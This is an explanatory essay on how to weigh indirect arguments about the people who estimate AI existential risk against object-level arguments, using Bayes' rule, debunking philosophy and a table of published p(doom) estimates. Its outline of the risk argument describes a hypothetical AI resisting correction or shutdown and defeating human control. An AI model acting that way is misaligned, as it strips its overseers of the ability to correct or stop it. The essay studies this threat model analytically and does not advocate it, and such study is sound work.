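# Indirect and object-level arguments about the size of AI existential risk

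## Two ways of disputing an estimate of AI risk

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. For some years, AI researchers, forecasters and company executives have estimated the probability that AI will cause one. People in the field call this probability p(doom), short for "probability of doom". The estimates differ enormously, and people who think the high ones are wrong have argued against them in two different ways.

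Suppose someone estimates a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe this century. One critic replies that the people who give such estimates are a like-minded group with careers at stake. Another replies that the third step of their argument fails. The first critic is making an indirect argument, which is an argument for changing an estimate because of facts about the people who hold it or how they came to hold it. The second is making an object-level argument, which is about the causal steps that would or would not lead from AI to catastrophe. A successful indirect argument produces a discount, meaning a reduction in the estimate or in the weight a listener gives to someone's estimate.

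Both replies appeared in the autumn of 2026. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that many people took his post for a blunder, or for "fear marketing" weeks before Anthropic's stock market listing. A month later the mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, disputed that AI systems can keep improving themselves without human help. Klainerman's objection was about what AI can do, while the marketing charge was about Anthropic and would have been the same whatever AI's abilities.

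### The object-level case in outline

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, describe two routes from AI to extinction. People could misuse AI or have an accident with it, for example by designing a lethal pathogen. Or an AI system could pursue goals that conflict with human survival. Most of the literature concerns conflicting goals, and the reasoning runs roughly like this:

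1. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want an AI system to do. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then could not eat.
2. Some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal: staying switched on, acquiring resources, keeping the final goal unchanged. A capable system will therefore tend to pursue them, whatever its purpose.
3. A system that can improve its own design may also get better at making improvements, and so go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a short time.
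4. People notice that the system is doing something they did not intend, and try to correct it or shut it down. It resists, because a shutdown would defeat its goal.
5. A system far better than people at planning and persuasion wins that contest, and people cannot regain control.

Some writers, including the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, assign a probability to each step of a similar argument and multiply the probabilities. A reader can examine each step without knowing who wrote it, even if no probabilities are given.

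Klainerman disputes the step about self-improvement. He grants that AI systems already improve parts of how they learn. AlphaEvolve, for example, has proposed changes to algorithms that help train its own underlying language model. But he denies that this comes close to a self-sustaining process. He compares it to the chemistry of life, where researchers can make many of a cell's components but still cannot assemble a working cell, partly because reactions that work in isolation may fail when combined. He also argues that optimisation finds unexpected things only within a space that people have defined beforehand, and asks what training objective could have led anyone from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. He wrote this weeks after OpenAI had announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, but he thinks that solving famous problems does not settle the question, because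 inventing new concepts is a different ability.

The comparison with cells is weak evidence, because we can't infer much about the difficulty of one assembly problem from that of another. The point about new concepts is stronger, because one could look for such concepts in AI systems. If Klainerman is right on both counts, a 20% estimate should fall by however much of it depended on runaway self-improvement, but some of it may not have. Misuse doesn't require a self-improving system, and human engineers could build very capable systems more slowly.

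### How far the estimates differ

A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and most later work borrows this question. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gives the distribution of the 1,321 answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers of a Harvard audience to nearly the same question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* contains forecasts that a standing panel of AI experts made in May and June 2026. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises an earlier exercise that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk. The sceptics were mainly superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range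 forecasts. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects some of the best-known estimates by individuals.

| Who | Outcome | Horizon | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, mainly superforecasters | AI-caused existential catastrophe | 2100 | 0.12% | *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* |
| Concerned experts in the same exercise | AI-caused existential catastrophe | 2100 | 20% | *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* |
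| Expert panel, if AI progress to 2030 is slow | AI-caused catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% (median) | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Expert panel, if AI progress to 2030 is rapid | AI-caused catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 10% (median) | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None given | 5% (median), 16.2% (mean) | Kauk |
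| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction | Ten years | Over 10% | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel-winning AI pioneer | Extinction | None given | 10–20% | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% | Axios |
| Audience at a Harvard event | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None given | 50.5% (mean, before the event) | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
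| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | "Doom" | None given | 99.99% | Axios |

Estimates can vary as much within a group as between groups. Among the AI researchers, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, gives no figure and says only that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

Ranking these figures by size would be misleading because they answer different questions. The expert panel's 10% covers the rest of the century, assumes rapid progress, and includes disasters that most of humanity survives. Hubinger's 10% covers ten years and counts only the death of everyone. Anyone who held Hubinger's view would therefore have to answer the panel's question with a figure well above 10%. However, the panel's question excludes a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs, while the researchers'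 question includes it. Swoboda and colleagues find that writers on both sides use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably, and they propose reserving "existential" for extinction. The definition matters because an argument that humans are very hard to wipe out lowers the chance of extinction but may not change the chance of permanent disempowerment.

Some people doubt that the numbers mean much. Hinton told CNN that anyone who offers one is reporting a gut feeling. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, the scientist and writer Nielsen (2023) calls "probability of doom" badly misleading because the outcome depends on choices that people have yet to make. He has also heard staff at AI companies use the phrase fatalistically. The expert panel's forecasts partly answer this complaint because they give separate estimates for slow and rapid progress.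 The panel's median is five times as high for rapid progress as for slow, so much of what looks like fatalism reflects a belief about how fast AI will develop.

### The people in the dispute

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and arithmetic to work out where money and careers do the most good. Rationalists are a related community that formed around the website LessWrong and is interested in probability and errors of reasoning. Much of the early writing on AI and extinction came from these two communities, and critics who speak of a like-minded group usually mean them.

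AI safety researchers study how to keep advanced systems under human control. Many of them work for AI companies, so one person can belong to several camps, as Hubinger and Paul Christiano do. Christiano expects people to lose control of any superintelligence they build without more robust alignment, and he joined the board of OpenAI in September 2026. People at AI companies do not all hold the same view, however. Nick Clegg was publicly sceptical of futuristic predictions about AI when he was president of global affairs at Meta. *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a chart that accompanies a book by William Leiss and Richard Smith, flags everyone who leads or co-founded a company building frontier AI as having a conflict of interest, and adds that this is "not an accusation of dishonesty".

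Academic critics such as Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell have mostly made their case in interviews and opinion pieces, and Swoboda and colleagues found hardly any scholarly work that sets it out systematically. In their account, Gebru questions the credibility of people who praise AI's potential and then warn of its dangers, which is an indirect argument. Mitchell doubts that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, which is an object-level argument. Both also say that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is doing now. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence for some critics' claim that this talk has driven investment in AI. Right or wrong, the complaint about distraction concerns how people should spend their attention and gives no reason to think extinction more or less likely.

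Generalist forecasters, especially superforecasters, are a somewhat different case. They have no particular expertise in AI, and people cite them for their record on other questions.

### Explaining a belief and refuting it

Indirect arguments risk committing the genetic fallacy, which is to treat the origin of a belief as if it settled whether the belief is true. C. S. Lewis described a common variety in a 1941 essay and called it Bulverism, after an imaginary character named Ezekiel Bulver. At age five, Bulver hears his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and hears his mother answer, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concludes that he can assume an opponent is wrong, without refuting him, and explain how he came to be so silly. Lewis objected to explaining an error before showing that there is one. If a man believes he has a large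 bank balance, nobody can tell whether this is wishful thinking by studying his psychology. Somebody has to check the sum first, and the man's wishes become relevant only if the sum is wrong, as an explanation of the error.

Everyday reasoning is nonetheless full of allowances for bias, and most of them are sensible. *Fallacies of relevance*, a chapter in a critical thinking textbook, explains that a lawyer may bring up a witness's past because the witness is asking the court to take a statement on trust. An argument can be assessed without trusting the person who makes it. The reference site Fallacy Files makes the same distinction about money. A celebrity's fee lowers the value of an endorsement, often to nothing, but an arguer's stake in the conclusion doesn't make the argument any worse. Uuk, for instance, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. That would matter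 if he were reporting an impression, but it matters little when a paper sets out its opponents' arguments as numbered premises that any reader can check.

Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, goes further and argues that real personal attacks are seldom errors of logic. He discusses a letter to a newspaper in which a fur industry executive answered Brigitte Bardot's plea against the Canadian seal hunt by listing her convictions for inciting hatred. The press had reported only an appeal from Bardot, not an argument, and had done so mainly because she was famous, so her standing was a fair target. A headline that a famous scientist puts AI risk at 20% can likewise be answered by questioning the scientist's standing.

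Lewis's bank balance is an easy case because anyone can redo the sum, which is not possible for a 20% chance of AI catastrophe. Once a listener has checked one of the argument's five steps for herself, the character of its author matters little. But getting from those steps to 20% is mostly judgement, when another careful reader can arrive at 2% or 60%, and a listener who cannot reconstruct that judgement has to take it on trust. To that extent the estimate is testimony, and facts about the person giving it are relevant. Nielsen thinks that much of the estimate rests on such judgement. He considers the arguments for and against both weak, because the problem is so hard, and thinks many people on either side end up choosing by "vibe, tribe, power, and self-interest".

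Admitting such facts carries a practical danger. Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that biases, especially unconscious ones, can make a personal attack seem effective even to people who recognise that it is irrelevant. A remark about careers may still affect a listener's view of the five steps after she has agreed that it is irrelevant to them. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who has written about the motives behind AI fears, concedes in *The Psychology of AI Doom* that arguments on the substance matter most.

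### What an indirect argument can conclude

The strongest conclusion is that warnings of catastrophe are false because the people who give them have careers at stake. This is the genetic fallacy. People with a motive for making a claim are sometimes right, and a safety researcher's salary doesn't affect how hard an AI system is to control.

A critic can argue more modestly that the estimate should be lower. This can be legitimate, but the critic has to show a bias that pushes the estimate upward and give some idea of its size. The charge of fear marketing, for example, lowers Hubinger's figure only if he would have named a smaller one without the prospect of a share sale. Axios points out that prominent people have given similar figures for years, and Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk freely about the dangers of AI. A stock market listing in 2026 does not explain those figures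 or his departure.

The most modest conclusion is that the source deserves less weight. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, a response to Hubinger's post, Gold (2026) objects that the public hears "10%" from a head of alignment science as an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. If that is right, the objection weakens a specialist's estimate of 0.1% as much as an estimate of 10%. Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 AI language models, whose answers had a median of 10% and agreed far more closely than the humans' had. But 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. Someone who has already taken the surveys into account should therefore give the models' answers very little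 additional weight, but this doesn't show whether 10% is too high.

Giving a source less weight can raise or lower a listener's estimate of AI risk, but critics often treat it as a reason for a lower one. Suppose a listener would put the risk at 4% on her own reading, and a source puts it at 20%. If she gives the two equal weight, simple averaging brings her to 12%. If she then learns that the source is unreliable and cuts its weight from a half to a quarter, her estimate falls to 8%. A listener whose own reading gives 30% would start at 25% and, on the same news, rise to 27.5%. Averaging is a crude rule, but under better rules too, a listener who gives a source less weight moves back towards what she would have believed without it, which may be higher or lower than the source's estimate.

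## When doubts about the arguer should change a probability

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how far a listener should move when she stops trusting a source. Her prior is the probability she assigns before she takes the evidence into account. The likelihood ratio is how probable the observation is if the risk is high, divided by how probable it is if the risk is low. The rule is simplest in terms of odds:

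*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% probability that the risk from AI is high, which is odds of 1 to 19. A group of experts then warns that it is high. She thinks they would do this with probability 0.8 if the risk were high and 0.2 if it were low, since experts make mistakes. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4, so her odds become 4 to 19, which is a probability of about 17%.

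Now a critic persuades her that the experts are biased. If their bias would have made them sound the alarm with probability 0.8 even at low risk, the ratio is 1 and she returns to 5%. She has no reason to go below 5%, because an alarm that was equally likely at high or low risk is not evidence of safety. If the bias instead raises the probability of a false alarm from 0.2 to only 0.5, the ratio is 1.6 and she ends at about 8%.

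| Her view of the experts | Chance of alarm if risk is high | Chance of alarm if risk is low | Likelihood ratio of an alarm | Her estimate after an alarm | Her estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 17% | 1% |
| Partly biased | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 8% | 2% |
| Equally likely to sound it either way | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 5% | 5% |

Nobody has measured these chances for AI experts, so we can't take a real discount from the example. It does show that a critic has to estimate how much more often the bias produces false alarms. It also shows that the discount shouldn't take her below 5%, but only if 5% is what she believed before she heard the experts. Many people's estimates already reflect years of warnings. Someone who is at 17% because of the experts should fall to 5% on learning that their alarm was worthless as evidence, while someone who is at 5% and never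 listened to them should not move.

The example also treats the risk as either high or low, so her 5% is the probability that the risk is high, not the probability of a catastrophe. If a catastrophe has a 50% chance in the high-risk case and a 1% chance in the low-risk case, her overall probability of catastrophe is 3.5%. The alarm raises that to 9.5%, and the discovery of partial bias lowers it to 4.8%.

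### How an advocate's bias can push an estimate below the prior

Eliezer Yudkowsky is a founder of the rationalist community and of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about advanced AI for two decades. He has written several parables about a box that may contain a diamond. In *The Bottom Line*, he contrasts two people who write down a conclusion about such boxes. A curious inquirer examines the boxes first and would have written a different conclusion if the boxes had looked different. A clever arguer writes for whichever owner paid more, so the conclusion is evidence only of which owner that was.

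In *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, the blogger dkl9 (2023) argues that this goes too far, because a convincing case is usually harder to build for a false claim than for a true one. If so, a convincing case is still some evidence that the claim is true.

True statements may be only weak evidence when the arguer chooses which ones to make. Say there are ten signs, each appearing independently on 60% of boxes with diamonds and 40% of empty ones. If a buyer checks three signs at random and finds all three, the likelihood ratio in favour of a diamond is 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4. Now suppose the arguer chooses which signs to mention and has time for three. About 99% of boxes with diamonds have at least three signs to mention, and so do 83% of empty ones, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.2.

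Suppose instead that the arguer has plenty of time, badly wants the sale, and still mentions only three signs. The buyer can infer that the other seven are missing. The likelihood ratio falls to about 0.2, and a buyer who began at 50% should drop to 16%. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence* raised a similar case, in which the arguer mentions none of the usual signs, only odd and inconclusive ones.

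An advocate's motives can help take an estimate below the prior only when a motivated search has produced a poor case. If a large, motivated community had searched for decades for reasons to fear AI and had found only a poor case, a likelihood ratio of 0.2 would take a 5% prior down to about 1%. The critic would have to show that the search was thorough, that a real danger would have left better arguments to find, and that the case is poor. The second claim is open to doubt, because a danger from systems that nobody has built yet might leave few signs in advance. The third requires reading the case, so a critic who wants to go below the prior has to do object-level work.

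### Once the listener has checked the argument

Suppose a neighbour who tends to exaggerate says that the bridge is closed, having read a notice beside it. Her habit of exaggerating matters until the listener drives past and reads the notice for himself. After that he can disregard both her word and her habit. The notice has screened off the neighbour, which means that one piece of evidence has made another redundant:

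*P(closed | notice and neighbour) = P(closed | notice)*

Arguments can screen off their authors in the same way. If AI is dangerous, there will tend to be good arguments that it is, and experts who come across them will tend to become worried. Someone who knows only that an expert is worried has to guess at the argument behind the worry, and the expert's credentials and incentives help with the guess. Once they have followed the argument themselves, they no longer need to guess. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) relies on this reasoning to answer a sceptical talk about AI risk by the web developer Maciej Cegłowski. MIRI accepts that an idea's resemblance to a crank's is some evidence against it, but thinks this first impression deserves little weight once the supposed crank has produced good arguments.

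Once a listener has evaluated an argument directly, the arguer's authority should no longer affect the listener's probability, whichever side the arguer is on. A listener who has found that one of the five steps from AI to extinction fails should not accept that step because a Nobel laureate believes it.

In practice, examining an argument never makes the arguer's reliability completely irrelevant. A better-informed person is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out, and a listener cannot remove that advantage by studying what the argument includes. Experts also judge some steps by intuitions that come from long experience. A listener may be able to confirm that a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, but have little idea how likely engineers are to notice in time, so she still relies on testimony for that part of the estimate.

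MIRI also proposes a test for arguments in general. A useful argument should be more likely to work when its conclusion is true than when it is false. In MIRI's example, one clown says that 2+2=4 and another says that 2+2=5. An insult about clowns works equally well against both, but the objection "what you said implies 0=1" works only against the clown who is wrong. Under Bayes' rule, the insult has a likelihood ratio of 1.

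MIRI distrusts the outside view, which judges a claim by the record of similar claims rather than by its own details. MIRI's example is Norman Borlaug, the plant scientist whose wheat varieties people credit with saving a billion lives. If he had predicted this, a critic could have replied that hardly anyone in history has done such a thing, but the same reply would have applied equally well to any boaster.

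MIRI is right that the reply could not have distinguished Borlaug from a boaster, but the reply is still useful for setting a starting probability. Because people like Borlaug are rare, a listener should start with a low probability and then update it on evidence about wheat. MIRI takes roughly this view itself when it discusses whether the present is a pivotal time in history, where it recommends a low prior and a willingness to update. A critic makes a mistake only by using the same low base rate again as an answer to the evidence.

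The test applies equally to warnings and dismissals. A vivid story about a machine that deceives its makers may be just as gripping whether or not such machines are likely, and if so, it should not change anyone's estimate of the risk.

### Listeners who cannot check

Screening off assumes that the listener can tell a good argument from a bad one. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes what happens when she can't. When he was young he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around planetary catastrophes, and found him obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and found them obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on for several rounds. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks. Several were almost as persuasive as Velikovsky, and their theories could not all be true, so he concluded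 that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the professors.

Alexander defends this as correct Bayesian reasoning. If a false argument would sound just as convincing to him as a true one, his being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 1, and he should keep his prior. He calls the habit "epistemic learned helplessness" and confines it to notoriously deceptive subjects that he knows little about. He also thinks the habit has a drawback, because only people who never acquire it can discover that something everyone believes is wrong, though they are also more likely to fall for quack medicine or terrorism.

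Alexander's way of discovering that he was gullible is useful beyond ancient history. A reader can take several incompatible arguments on one question and count how many convince her. If she reads four and all of them do, she has been convinced by at least three false arguments. A reader who finds the best cases for and against AI catastrophe equally compelling has learned something about her own judgement, but nothing yet about AI.

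His solution is harder to apply to AI. He could defer to a profession that had studied the ancient Near East for generations and largely agreed about it. A reader who distrusts her own judgement about AI finds that one group of informed people puts the risk at 0.12% and another puts it at 20%. The advice to keep her prior is sound, but she can't use it to choose between these estimates.

The philosopher Moti Mizrahi would also question falling back on professors. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* collects studies in which experts showed much the same biases as beginners. A suggested starting figure swayed estate agents' valuations, as it did students'. Expert police drivers overrated their own driving. The order in which professional philosophers read moral dilemmas affected their verdicts, even on dilemmas they knew well. Mizrahi asks who would trust a watch that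 was right 55% of the time, and concludes that nobody has justified the assumption that an expert's judgement is evidence at all.

That conclusion is too strong. If a source answers a yes-or-no question correctly 55% of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no, its likelihood ratio is 0.55/0.45, or about 1.2, which is weak evidence, but still evidence. Two groups can also share a bias while one of them knows much more. An estate agent and a student may both shift their estimates towards a suggested price, but the agent's may still be closer to the true price. To make his survey more systematic, Mizrahi searched a database for articles containing the words "expert", "novice", "bias" and "judgment", and kept 17 of the 21 it returned. That search is likely to find studies of biases but miss studies of what experts do well. His evidence supports the weaker conclusion that expertise in AI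 doesn't protect experts from ordinary errors, whether they put the risk at 0.1% or 20%.

### Evidence that somebody has already filtered

A reader who can check an argument may still go wrong, because she can check only the evidence she is shown. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky imagines a clever arguer who is legally forbidden to lie but free to leave things out. The buyer could verify each of the three signs on the box and still be badly misled if she treated them as a random sample of the evidence.

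Facts about the source therefore matter even to a reader who has checked every sentence, because they help her guess what is missing. If she learns that a list of alarming AI experiments came from an organisation that looks for alarming results, she can accept that they all took place, but she still has to ask how many other experiments the organisation ran, and how many alarming results it would have found to report if AI systems were mostly well behaved. The same questions apply to a company's list of reassuring tests.

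Hearing advocates for both sides helps because each has a motive to mention what the other left out. It helps less if one side has had many more people searching for evidence, or if neither side has a reason to mention an awkward fact. Checking the evidence directly is best, but readers of the AI literature can seldom rerun the experiments and see all the results.

### Arguments whose flaw one cannot find

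The philosopher Jeremy Fantl (2018) goes further than Alexander in *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, arguing that a person can know an argument is misleading even though every step seems compelling and she can't find the mistake. Lacking expertise can make this easier to know. Ballantyne (2024) explains in *Let Me Think About It More* that surprising evidence is stronger than unsurprising evidence, and it is no surprise when a beginner fails to find the flaw in a technical argument.

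In an invented example, an expert would miss the flaw in a bad argument 10% of the time and find no flaw in a good one 95% of the time. The expert's failure to find a flaw then has a likelihood ratio of 9.5 in the argument's favour. If a beginner would miss the flaw 90% of the time and find no flaw in a good argument 98% of the time, the beginner's failure has a ratio of about 1.1. When neither finds a flaw, the expert should therefore raise their probability that the argument is good substantially, while the beginner may reasonably leave theirs almost unchanged.

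Ballantyne agrees with Fantl that people can sometimes dismiss an argument they cannot refute, but he disagrees about what entitles them to. His example is an article by scientists paid by the tobacco industry, which concludes that nobody has shown that smoking causes cancer. A reader who can't fault the article may still reject it, because she knows what the great majority of informed scientists think and knows that the authors have a motive. Fantl thinks she could do without that knowledge and rely on how obvious the truth seems to her. Ballantyne replies that an amateur's sense of what is obvious in a technical field hasn't been trained on the facts, so it can be right only by luck. He adds that an amateur who thinks about her position should find it uncomfortable, since she is still confident only because she did not do the work that might have changed her mind.

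Both accounts give less help with AI than either side might like. Fantl's principle protects knowledge that a person already has. Ballantyne warns that anyone who applies it without such knowledge will only entrench a mistake, and people often can't tell whether they know something or just think they do. Someone who finds it obvious that machines will never threaten humanity and someone who finds it obvious that they will could both use the principle to ignore each other indefinitely. Ballantyne's own justification requires a settled expert consensus as well as a motive. The tobacco scientists' funding explained why a few people disagreed with a conclusion that a huge body of data already supported, but it did not refute them by itself. In the AI dispute, a critic can point to motives but not to such a consensus.

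### When the history of a belief is a reason to doubt it

So far the listener has been judging other people, but the philosophical literature on debunking is mostly about what a believer should do when she learns that her own belief has a suspect origin. Philosophers distinguish first-order evidence, which bears directly on the question, from higher-order evidence, which bears on how well someone has handled the first-order evidence. For example, a study of how AI systems respond to shutdown commands is first-order evidence about AI risk, while learning that you were drunk when you read the study is higher-order evidence.

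The standard example comes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it. Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen had to conclude that in some sense he believed in the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, which is no reason to think the distinction is sound. Many people in the AI dispute are in a similar position, since they know roughly the same arguments as their opponents but learned them among different people.

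Ronald Dworkin, a philosopher of law, suggested that people whose upbringing inclined them towards a well-supported belief can count this as good luck. On this view, Cohen need not worry, because only the quality of his reasons matters and a believer never has to revise for higher-order reasons. Vavova (2016) answers in *Irrelevant Influences* that this would allow people to ignore even the plainest evidence of error. Someone who learns that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine should doubt it, even though the hypnosis has no bearing on which city is the capital.

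Roger White's 2010 paper *You Just Believe That Because…* argues that the history of a belief is not in itself a reason to doubt it, and that any sceptical force it seems to have comes from something else, such as disagreement. White agrees that Cohen should worry, but because intelligent people who know the arguments think he is wrong. Vavova replies that although disagreement and a suspicious history often occur together, a belief can have a suspicious history even when nobody disagrees with it. If a dictator had brainwashed the whole population, nobody would disagree, but a citizen who found out would still have reason to doubt what she believed.

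This affects how a listener should treat the charge that people worried about AI are a like-minded group. If White is right, a listener who has already allowed for disagreement among informed people has no further reason to revise her probability when she learns the group's history. If Vavova is right, she might have a reason, provided the history shows that something has gone wrong with the group's reasoning.

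Vavova's account of when doubts about the arguer should change a probability starts from an imaginary experiment. Volunteers watch a short video and then read data on whether pets help chronically ill patients. Afterwards they learn that half of them were shown hidden cues in the video that made them misread the data. The experimenters won't say which half. A volunteer who now believes in pet therapy can't reasonably argue that pet therapy works, that she believes it works, and that she therefore must not have been shown the cues, because that argument relies on her own reading of the data, which is in doubt.

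Vavova concludes from this that, to the extent that a person has good independent reason to think she is mistaken about something, she must revise her confidence accordingly, as far as she can. "Independent" means that the reason may not rest on the disputed belief or on the arguments for it. "Good" excludes mere possibilities. Anyone might be a brain in a vat or have watched a doctored video at some time, but the volunteers have learned that there is a one in two chance that they watched one. "Accordingly" means that the direction and size of the revision depend on the details of the case, because a person can't correct for an influence without knowing which way it changed her confidence.

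Many remarks about the psychology of AI fears fail this test. Someone who tells a safety researcher that she may believe in catastrophe because it makes her work feel important has only raised a possibility. It becomes a good reason to change a probability when someone shows that people with that motive overestimate risks, and by roughly how much. The researcher cannot dismiss such evidence by repeating the argument for catastrophe, because she may have been too easily persuaded by it.

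It is harder to say what she may use instead. If she sets aside every argument about AI, she has little left to help her judge whether she is reliable about AI. Vavova admits that philosophers still need to explain more fully what counts as independent evidence. A record of forecasts on other subjects and a comparison of people who joined the field for different reasons would both qualify.

Some philosophers try to avoid this problem by appealing to permissivism, the view that the same evidence can rationally support more than one conclusion. If one careful reader can rationally arrive at 2% and another at 60%, then perhaps neither has to care that she might have reached the other's estimate. Vavova answers that a person can still break her own standards. If a researcher believes in weighing both sides equally but discovers that she has read forty papers by her friends and two by their critics,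 she has made an error even if permissivism is true.

Debunking someone else adds a further requirement. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, starts from the fact that people get most of their beliefs from others. When someone disagrees with her, a person can dismiss what they say as biased and keep her own view. To do this honestly, she needs good reason to think both that the other person is biased and that she is not biased to a similar degree herself. The second condition is easy to neglect because people notice bias in others much more readily than in themselves. A critic who discounts the safety researchers because of their social circle therefore has to consider whether her own circle has biased her against them to a similar degree.

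Much of the evidence about people in the AI dispute will be suggestive but fall short of what Vavova asks for. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls such situations "gray cases". In these cases, learning about an influence on a belief gives someone reason to worry and, in Yarandi's view, to inquire further, but not to give up the belief. A safety researcher who notices that nearly all her friends share her estimate might keep it for now and look for the best critic she can find.

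### Half-trusting an argument

Vavova's volunteers have a 50% chance of having read the data correctly. A listener who half trusts an argument about AI can reason in the same way. Let *t* be the probability that the argument is sound, *p* the probability of catastrophe if it is, and *q* the probability of catastrophe if it is not. Then her overall estimate is

*P = t·p + (1 − t)·q*

Suppose someone gives an argument a 50% chance of being sound. She would put the risk of catastrophe at 80% if it is sound and 5% if it is not. Her overall estimate is then 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 5%, or 42.5%. The arithmetic is the same as for averaging two people's estimates, but here the weight is the probability that the argument is sound, and with these definitions the formula is exact.

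People make two mistakes with arguments they half believe. One is to treat "I'm not convinced" as permission to return to 5%. Someone who gives the argument a 50% chance of being sound must put the probability of catastrophe at 40% or more, whatever she thinks would happen if the argument failed. To reach 10% with the same *p* and *q*, she would have to give the argument less than a 7% chance of being sound. The other mistake is to forget *q* and assume that refuting an argument for catastrophe makes catastrophe impossible. Even if an argument about runaway self-improvement is worthless, AI could still help somebody release a pathogen.

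The less she trusts the argument, the more her estimate depends on *q*:

| Chance that the argument is sound | Estimate if *q* is 1% | Estimate if *q* is 5% | Estimate if *q* is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40.5% | 42.5% | 55% |
| 10% | 8.9% | 12.5% | 35% |
| 1% | 1.8% | 5.8% | 30.5% |

In the bottom row, the argument hardly matters. Two people could agree that it is almost certainly unsound and that its supporters are biased, and still differ by a factor of 17 because they use different values of *q*. A critic who has discredited the people with high estimates therefore still has to defend a value of *q*.

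That value also needs a basis. Someone might base it on how rarely species like ours have died out, how earlier technologies turned out, or what superforecasters say. Each of these is open to its own doubts. If *q* is the superforecasters' 0.12%, then facts about superforecasters become relevant, including whether their skill at short-range questions carries over to a question about the year 2100. A worried person who says that the future of AI is so uncertain that *q* must be at least 30% also needs to explain why, because uncertainty alone doesn't favour 30% over 3%.

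### Why discounts do not multiply

Critics of high estimates usually give more than one reason for doubt. It is a mistake to cut the estimate again for each reason, even if each cut looks moderate. Suppose someone halves a 20% estimate because the people who hold it are alike, halves it again because their careers depend on it, again because apocalyptic ideas are attractive, and again because sceptics never join the field. The result is 1.25%.

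The critic's four reasons overlap. People who find apocalyptic ideas attractive may be the ones who take jobs in AI safety, make friends there and come to resemble one another. In that case the critic has described a single cause four times. In the earlier example, bias raised the chance of a false alarm from 0.2 to 0.5. If careers and friendships would mislead the same experts on the same occasions, adding careers to the account leaves the chance at 0.5 and the listener's estimate at 8%. If careers would cause some extra false alarms and raise the chance to 0.65, her estimate drops to about 6%, a fall of two percentage points compared with nine for the first bias.

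Repeated halving can also bring the estimate as close to zero as a critic likes, if the critic keeps adding reasons. A fifth and sixth would bring it to about 0.3%. But doubts about witnesses can only cancel the effect of their testimony. If the listener would have said 5% without them, no number of reasons to distrust them should take her below that, unless she has also learned that they searched hard for evidence and found little.

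A discount for doubts about the arguers can also overlap with an object-level objection. Suppose a reader decides that the step about self-improvement is weak and lowers her estimate accordingly. If she lowers it again because groupthink made people overlook that weakness, she has counted the same error twice. A further cut would be justified only for errors that she suspects but hasn't found.

The same caution applies to evidence for high estimates. If ten experts learned the argument from the same book, their warnings are not ten independent pieces of evidence, so a listener can't multiply ten likelihood ratios of 4 either.

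### Four tests for an indirect argument

The following tests apply to anyone who gives a reason to discount a warning or a reassurance about AI.

1. *Does the observation depend on the risk being low?* Many people now earn a living from AI safety. That would be true if the danger were imaginary and money had attracted them, and it would be true if the danger were real and employers had responded to it. Unless the observation is more probable in the low-risk case, it cannot lower an estimate directly. It may still cancel some of the weight that the listener had given to those people's word.

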